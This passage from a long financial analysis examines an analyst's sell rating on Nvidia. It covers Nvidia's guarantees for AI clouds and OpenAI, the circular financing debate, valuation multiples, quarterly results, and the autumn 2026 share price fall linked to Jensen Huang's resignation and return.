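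Nvidia's later disclosures partly support him. In its filing for July 2026, Nvidia listed $29 billion of cloud service agreements for its own research and, separately, $36 billion of "AI cloud agreements". In these AI cloud agreements, an AI cloud buys Nvidia's products and Nvidia commits to renting capacity from it. The AI cloud can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better rate, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as others use the capacity. This is very close to the backstop Goldberg described. Nvidia did not split the 2025 figure in this way, so he may not have been right about all of the $26 billion.

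Unlike an ordinary discount, these agreements can also earn Nvidia money. Kress said that Nvidia guarantees a minimum income on part of a data centre and receives a share of what the neocloud earns above that minimum. If demand stays strong, Nvidia is paid for the chips and also gets a share of the rent.

### Commitments and guarantees

By the summer of 2026 Nvidia had made many other promises, which carry quite different risks even though headlines often add them together. The amounts below come from the July filing, which includes the OpenAI guarantees signed in August.

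| Commitment | Amount | What Nvidia has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity | $279 billion | To buy memory, manufacturing and other supplies for its own products |
| Cloud service agreements | $29 billion | To rent computing for its own research |
| Own data centre leases and capital expenditure | $33 billion | To pay for its own buildings and equipment |
| Equity investments | $25 billion | To buy stakes in AI labs, infrastructure financiers and other private companies |
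| AI cloud agreements | $36 billion | To rent capacity that AI clouds do not sell to others |
| Leases meant for third parties | $20 billion | To lease data centres that it expects to pass on to others |
| Guarantees for AI clouds | $3.5 billion | To cover certain leases if the AI cloud defaults |
| Guarantees for OpenAI | $105 billion | To cover part of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a site in Ohio if it defaults |

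The total is $530.5 billion, which must be the source of the figure in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. Only $108.5 billion of it is guarantees. More than half is for buying supplies, which doesn't create demand for Nvidia's products. In November, Shilov reported a later total of $540 billion, which probably leaves out the guarantees, because supply commitments alone had grown by $111 billion since July.

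The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* is closer to Goldberg's concern, and compares Nvidia to "something of a central bank" for these companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, divides the total into $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments and about $7 billion of direct investment. The $164.5 billion is the sum of the last four rows of the table, but $105 billion of it supports OpenAI's site, so the support for neoclouds themselves is at most about $67 billion.

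The OpenAI guarantees cover leases for 4.25 gigawatts of computing in Pike County, Ohio, on a campus owned by the developer SB Energy. They take effect in nine phases as the buildings are finished, and Nvidia expects the first in fiscal 2029. Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays rent over 20 years, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. Kress estimated that each generation of equipment there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, so Nvidia is risking up to $105 billion to secure sales that could be considerably larger. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that she added in November that the guarantees would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing were under way.

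When Goldberg listed Nvidia's obligations in 2025, he warned that a planned investment in OpenAI, not yet signed, could add another $100 billion. The guarantees are a different kind of promise, but he was right that Nvidia's support for OpenAI could become that large.

### Circular financing

Critics call it circular financing when a supplier gives customers money or credit that they use to buy its products. In August 2026, Kress acknowledged that "some will call this circular financing" but said Nvidia saw it differently. She described the labs as exceptional companies with fast-growing demand but no long credit history. She said that Nvidia was not making loans, that independent lenders judged every data centre project on its merits, and that other customers could use the same chips if one failed. She concluded that "our risk is limited" (Fortune, 2026).

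Nvidia could survive some defaults. It earned $64.9 billion in the October quarter, so two quarters like that would cover all $108.5 billion of its guarantees. Demand also looks strong for now. In October, Huang called neocloud demand "off the charts" (Dina, 2026, *Huang*).

The argument about independent lenders is weaker, because they already have Nvidia's promise when they make their decisions. Kress said that the minimum revenue guarantee "gives lenders the confidence to underwrite the project". Moving chips to another customer would work well if one lab failed while the rest were short of computing, but badly in the general slump that Goldberg is worried about, when many customers would have chips to spare.

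Kress also said that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading labs, which she called a small fraction of the free cash flow it expected over the same period. But in the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in companies of all kinds, or about 60% of the cash its operations produced after capital expenditure.

Nvidia estimates that labs supported by its balance sheet will provide roughly a quarter of its business next year. Kress said the rest would go to customers with investment-grade credit ratings or to companies backed by such a customer. Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue is on course for about $424 billion. If revenue grew 70% the following year, a quarter of it would be $180 billion. Some of those sales would probably happen without Nvidia's help, and nobody outside the companies can say how many, but the supported part of the business is too large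 to treat as a side issue.

Goldberg had also warned in October 2025 that the collapse of an obscure company could start a chain reaction through the supply chain. A year later neoclouds were having trouble raising money. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15% to 20% in one week, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%, according to Parekh. Dina reports that Nvidia was in talks to support Firmus, an Australian neocloud that had tried and failed to list its shares. No chain reaction had started by then, perhaps partly because Nvidia was ready to step in.

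### What a price of $180 assumes

In August 2025 Nvidia traded at nearly 45 times forecast earnings, according to Invezz, and Goldberg argued that this price assumed near-flawless execution and lasting dominance of AI. The valuation is now very different. At $180, his last known target and close to the market price in early November 2026, the shares cost about 11 times the $15.91 that analysts expect Nvidia to earn in fiscal 2028. (The two multiples may not look equally far ahead, which would exaggerate the fall.)

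Press coverage of Goldberg's notes does not give the multiple behind his targets, so the multiples here are only illustrative. If a fair price for Nvidia were 20 times earnings, $180 would imply earnings of $9 a share, 43% below the analysts' forecast. At 15 times earnings, it would imply $12 a share, 25% below the forecast. Nvidia earned about $7.50 a share in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, including gains on its investments. Earnings of $9 for all of fiscal 2028 would therefore be a fall from this year's level, whereas analysts expect a steep rise.

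Goldman Sachs draws the opposite conclusion from the low multiple. It argues that the share price already allows for Nvidia to lose market share, so losing some business to custom chips would not make the stock a bad investment. This reverses Goldberg's argument about expectations. Goldman has also become less optimistic. It kept its buy rating after the November results, but with a target of $220, down from $300 on 9 November.

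A low multiple can also be misleading. Shares in cyclical companies, including many chipmakers, often look cheapest near the top of a boom, because investors start to expect lower profits before analysts cut their forecasts. Goldberg could argue that $15.91 is a peak figure that depends on customers who need Nvidia's help to pay. If Nvidia lost all its sales to those customers, a quarter of its business, and profits fell in proportion, it would earn about $11.90 a share. A price of $180 would then be about 15 times earnings, which is not obviously high for a company that is still growing. It would probably look expensive only if the hyperscalers cut their spending as well.

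## How has the call fared against Nvidia's results and share price?

Nvidia's results since April 2025 have been much better than Goldberg expected. Its share price more than doubled by early October 2026, then fell over 40% in two months. How good his sell rating looks therefore depends heavily on the date and on whether it is judged by Nvidia's own share price or against other chip stocks.

### Results since the sell rating

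The figures below come from Nvidia's quarterly releases, though a few older ones must be calculated from half-year and annual totals. Operating profit is a better guide than net profit here because it excludes gains on shares in other companies, which Nvidia (2026) reported as $23.7 billion for the first half of fiscal 2027.

| Quarter ended | Revenue | Data centre revenue | Gross margin | Operating profit |
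|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | about $39 billion | 60.5% | $21.6 billion |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | about $41 billion | 72.4% | $28.4 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $51.2 billion | 73.4% | $36.0 billion |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | $62.3 billion | about 75% | $44.3 billion |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $75.2 billion | 74.9% | $53.5 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion | 75.0% | $63.7 billion |
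| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | 74.8% | $77.5 billion |

Nvidia's April 2025 quarter ended three days before Goldberg's first note. Its margin was low because of a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China before the US government restricted its export. Excluding that charge, operating profit has roughly tripled since that quarter.

Nvidia also beat its own revenue forecasts, exceeding $91 billion by 6% in the July 2026 quarter and $108 billion by 7% in the October quarter. Analysts had expected $109.15 billion for the October quarter, according to *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang* (Phillips, 2026).

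For the quarter ending in January 2027, Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, with none from data centre computing in China. That would be 12% more than in the October quarter, but the January quarter has an extra week. Over 14 weeks, it averages about $9.3 billion a week, only 4% more than the October quarter's $8.9 billion. If Nvidia beat this forecast by 7% too, weekly sales would grow by about 12%, compared with 20% in the October quarter. This is the closest Nvidia's figures come to the slowdown Goldberg predicted for 2026, but only growth would slow, and only at the very end of the year. A single forecast is also weak evidence that this will happen.

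Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72%, a forecast Thoelcke had cited a week before the November report. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Q3 2027* (2026) attributes the drop to the cost of starting up production of Vera Rubin. If that explanation is right, the margin should recover as production settles. It would probably stay low if Nvidia were cutting prices to keep customers from buying custom chips, so the next few quarters' margins will be a useful test of Goldberg's argument about competition.

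Goldberg's worry that customers can't afford Nvidia's products gets some support from their slower payments. In the July 2026 quarter, the amount customers owed Nvidia rose by $22.3 billion to $63.1 billion. Thoelcke notes that Nvidia was waiting an average of 60 days for payment, up from 45. Its operations produced $24.1 billion of cash that quarter, down from $50.3 billion the quarter before. Large orders near the end of a quarter can have the same effect, so customers weren't necessarily struggling to pay.

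### The share price and the three targets

Nvidia closed at about $109 on the day before Goldberg's first note. By mid-December 2025 the shares had gained 62%, and in May 2026 they were at $219.50. They reached their record on 6 October 2026. By 4 December they were almost 45% lower, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Dow Jones' *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026) puts the lost market value at about $2.4 trillion. These figures don't agree exactly, but they imply a record of roughly $240 to $250.

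Dow Jones also reports that the shares fell another 5.3% in early trading on 7 December, to about $131.40. That implies they closed at about $139 on Friday, 4 December, 27% above the price when Goldberg first advised selling.

Goldberg's first target, $100, was far too low. In May 2026, just over a year after he set it, the shares traded at more than $200. The other analysts' average target, $164.29, was also too low, but much closer.

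Goldberg's second target did far better. He had raised it to $140 by 21 November 2025, and the shares fell below that level almost exactly a year later. They rebounded, then ended the first week of December within about a dollar of $140. His May 2026 target of $180 still has several months left, but the shares fell below it in November.

Goldberg has advised clients to sell since April 2025, so that is the fair date to judge the rating from. As a forecast of a lower share price, it has been wrong throughout, and at the October record it was wrong by well over 100%. The rating can look good from a later starting date. Someone who sold at $177 in December 2025 had avoided a 21% loss a year later, and someone who sold in May 2026 had avoided a 37% loss.

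### Compared with other chip stocks

Goldberg's claim that Nvidia would lag its peers has held up better. From the end of April to mid-December 2025, Nvidia rose 62%, while Broadcom rose 78% and AMD about 116%. Broadcom was Goldberg's favourite from the start.

He was less successful with AMD. He downgraded the stock after it had risen 69%, and it rose another 28% before mid-December. He also expected Qualcomm to do better than Nvidia, but it had gained much less since April. So he was right about the two companies that compete most directly for Nvidia's business and, up to that point, wrong about Qualcomm.

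The comparison probably still favours him. Nvidia is up only 27% since April 2025. To be doing worse, Broadcom would have to have lost 29% of its mid-December value, and AMD 41%. In May 2026, Kawa reported in *What Wall Street's saying about Nvidia's Q1 results* that AMD, Intel and Arm had all outperformed that year. They sell or design general-purpose processors, which AI agents need in large numbers. The autumn selloff hit AI stocks in general, but Nvidia had problems the others did not share.

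Goldberg's reasoning about the peers only partly explains these gains. He expected AMD to win business with cheaper AI chips, and it has sold more of them. But demand for AMD's ordinary processors also helped the stock, and those had little to do with his case against Nvidia. Nvidia sells such processors too, and in May Huang expected them to bring in $20 billion of revenue in 2026.

### The fall of autumn 2026

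In late October 2026, after a report in the New York Times, Huang admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore that buys Nvidia's chips. US officials accuse the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, and Huang disputes it. On 8 November Nvidia's board opened an investigation into whether the relationship broke American law or company policy. Huang resigned four days later, and Kress, the chief financial officer, took over as interim chief executive.

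After the November results, the board said it "did not intend to reinstate" him, according to Inquisitr, citing NBC News. The board then reversed its decision under pressure from President Trump, Vice President JD Vance and other officials, and announced his return on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Events since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | about $240 to $250 | Record high |
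| 6 November | $186.64 | AI stocks fall; first reports about Huang |
| 17 November | $155.46 | Board investigation; Huang resigns; analysts downgrade |
| About 20 November | $124.50 (low) | Strong results; board rules out Huang's return |
| Late November | about $172 (high of the rebound) | Huang returns |
| 1 December | $154.57 | Renewed selling |
| 4 December | about $139 | Huang testifies in the Senate; Nvidia delays its quarterly report |

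*Nvidia-Aktie nach +20%* (2026), from the German site FinanzNachrichten, gives the low and the size of the rebound. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average* (2026) gives the price for 1 December.

Goldberg defended Huang in a note of 10 November, two days before the resignation. He wrote that there was "an organized political campaign against" Huang and that losing him would be "a major problem for the company", MarketWatch reported. Dozens of managers report directly to Huang. Goldberg thought this let Nvidia move quickly, but it also involved Huang in every major decision, which is one reason he would be hard to replace. Goldberg also credited Huang with bold moves, and MarketWatch's example is the investment in neoclouds that Goldberg had spent a year criticizing. He was cautious about reports that some officials resented Huang's closeness to Trump,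 but said that if they were true, "there may be further bad news to come."

Aletheia Capital and Bernstein dropped their buy ratings that month for different reasons. According to Thoelcke, Aletheia also withdrew its $340 target, and cited "potential turmoil at the company" and Nvidia's AI Computing Partner program, apparently its scheme for supporting AI clouds. Rasgon of Bernstein wanted to know who would now approve Nvidia's next big bet on chip design. He also worried about smuggling. Direct sales to China are only about 8% of revenue, but he thought the risk lay among customers in Taiwan, where it is harder to measure, 24/7 Wall St. reported.

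On 4 December Nvidia missed the deadline for its quarterly report for the first time since 2006. It also disclosed a material weakness in its financial controls, meaning a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Nvidia attributed the weakness to senior managers who had set a poor example and failed to report relationships as company policy required. The company told investors to stop relying on earlier assurances about its controls, including a report by its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers.

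The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, is looking into Nvidia's accounting practices, according to a Reuters report cited in MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). Nvidia has not withdrawn any financial results and said the weakness had not led to misstatements in them. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought this "appears to remove the bigger risk".

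### How much his reasons explain

The week of 17 November gives the clearest evidence of what was moving the price. Nvidia reported better results than analysts expected, and the shares rose 2.3% in after-hours trading. Over the next few days they fell to 20% below their pre-results price, as investors learned that Huang would not be coming back. When he did come back, they rebounded by almost 38% from the low. Goldberg's reasons for the sell rating (custom chips, AI budgets and Nvidia's support for neoclouds) had hardly changed in the meantime, so they explain very little of that week's fall.

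Goldberg's reasons may explain more of the earlier fall. The shares lost between a fifth and a quarter of their value from 6 October to 6 November, before the board had opened its investigation, and Dow Jones describes a wider selloff in AI stocks alongside the scrutiny of Huang. At the peak of the rebound, after Huang had returned to his job, the shares were still about 30% below their record. Goldberg's reasons could account for roughly that 30% at most by late November, and probably less, because the investigations and the threat of tighter export controls continued after Huang's return.

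The 7.8% fall in the shares on 4 December also had several causes. It followed a report that Nvidia would probably miss its deadline, but *Nvidia nach Jensen Huangs Anhörung* (2026), another FinanzNachrichten article, also links the selling to reports that OpenAI had missed internal revenue targets. OpenAI is a large Nvidia customer, and a shortfall in its sales is close to what Goldberg had been warning about, especially since Nvidia has guaranteed part of its rent.

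When Goldberg complained of "opaque accounting" in 2025, he meant the way Nvidia reports its commitments to rent computing from its own customers. The material weakness instead concerns undisclosed relationships and the behaviour of senior managers, so the accounting trouble fits his warnings less well than it first appears to. If the SEC's inquiry turns out to cover those commitments, he will have a better claim to have predicted the trouble.

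Nothing in Goldberg's published case pointed to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. He originally listed geopolitics as a risk, and the Huang affair involves China and export controls, but such a general warning covers almost anything that might happen between Washington and Beijing. Nvidia is now checking whether some shipments in Taiwan followed American rules. The consequences could be large because customers based there provide over a quarter of its revenue.

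His argument about valuation has held up better. The shares fell a long way when bad news came, even though profits had more than doubled in a year and analysts were still raising their profit forecasts in early November. The price fell because investors became willing to pay less for each dollar of expected profit. At $139 the shares cost about nine times the earnings that analysts forecast for fiscal 2028, compared with the multiple of nearly 45 that Goldberg had objected to in August 2025.

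### What the bulls and the press made of it

Before the autumn, most analysts treated falls in the share price as unimportant. When Nvidia's shares dropped after its May 2026 results, the fourth such drop in a row, Vivek Arya of Bank of America wrote, "We ignore this noise." He raised his target from $320 to $350, and Rasgon raised his from $300 to $315, Kawa reported. They had some reason for confidence, because the earlier drops had not lasted. The shares set a record less than five months after the May results.

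In November 2025, when the shares were still more than 60% above their price at Goldberg's first note, an article by Shanthi M was already headlined "Is Nvidia's Lone Bear Vindicated?". A year later Thoelcke asked much the same question and decided that the company's results still favoured the bulls, although the financing commitments and the problems on the board deserved attention. He also pointed out that nearly every analyst already recommended the stock, so few upgrades were left to lift it, and one setback could lead many of them to downgrade it at once.

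Most analysts remained positive on Nvidia, at least at first. The average price target on 9 November was still $327.14, more than twice the closing price on 4 December. Aletheia and Bernstein had stopped recommending the shares, but Goldberg still had the only sell rating. His last known target, $180, was by then about 30% above the market price.
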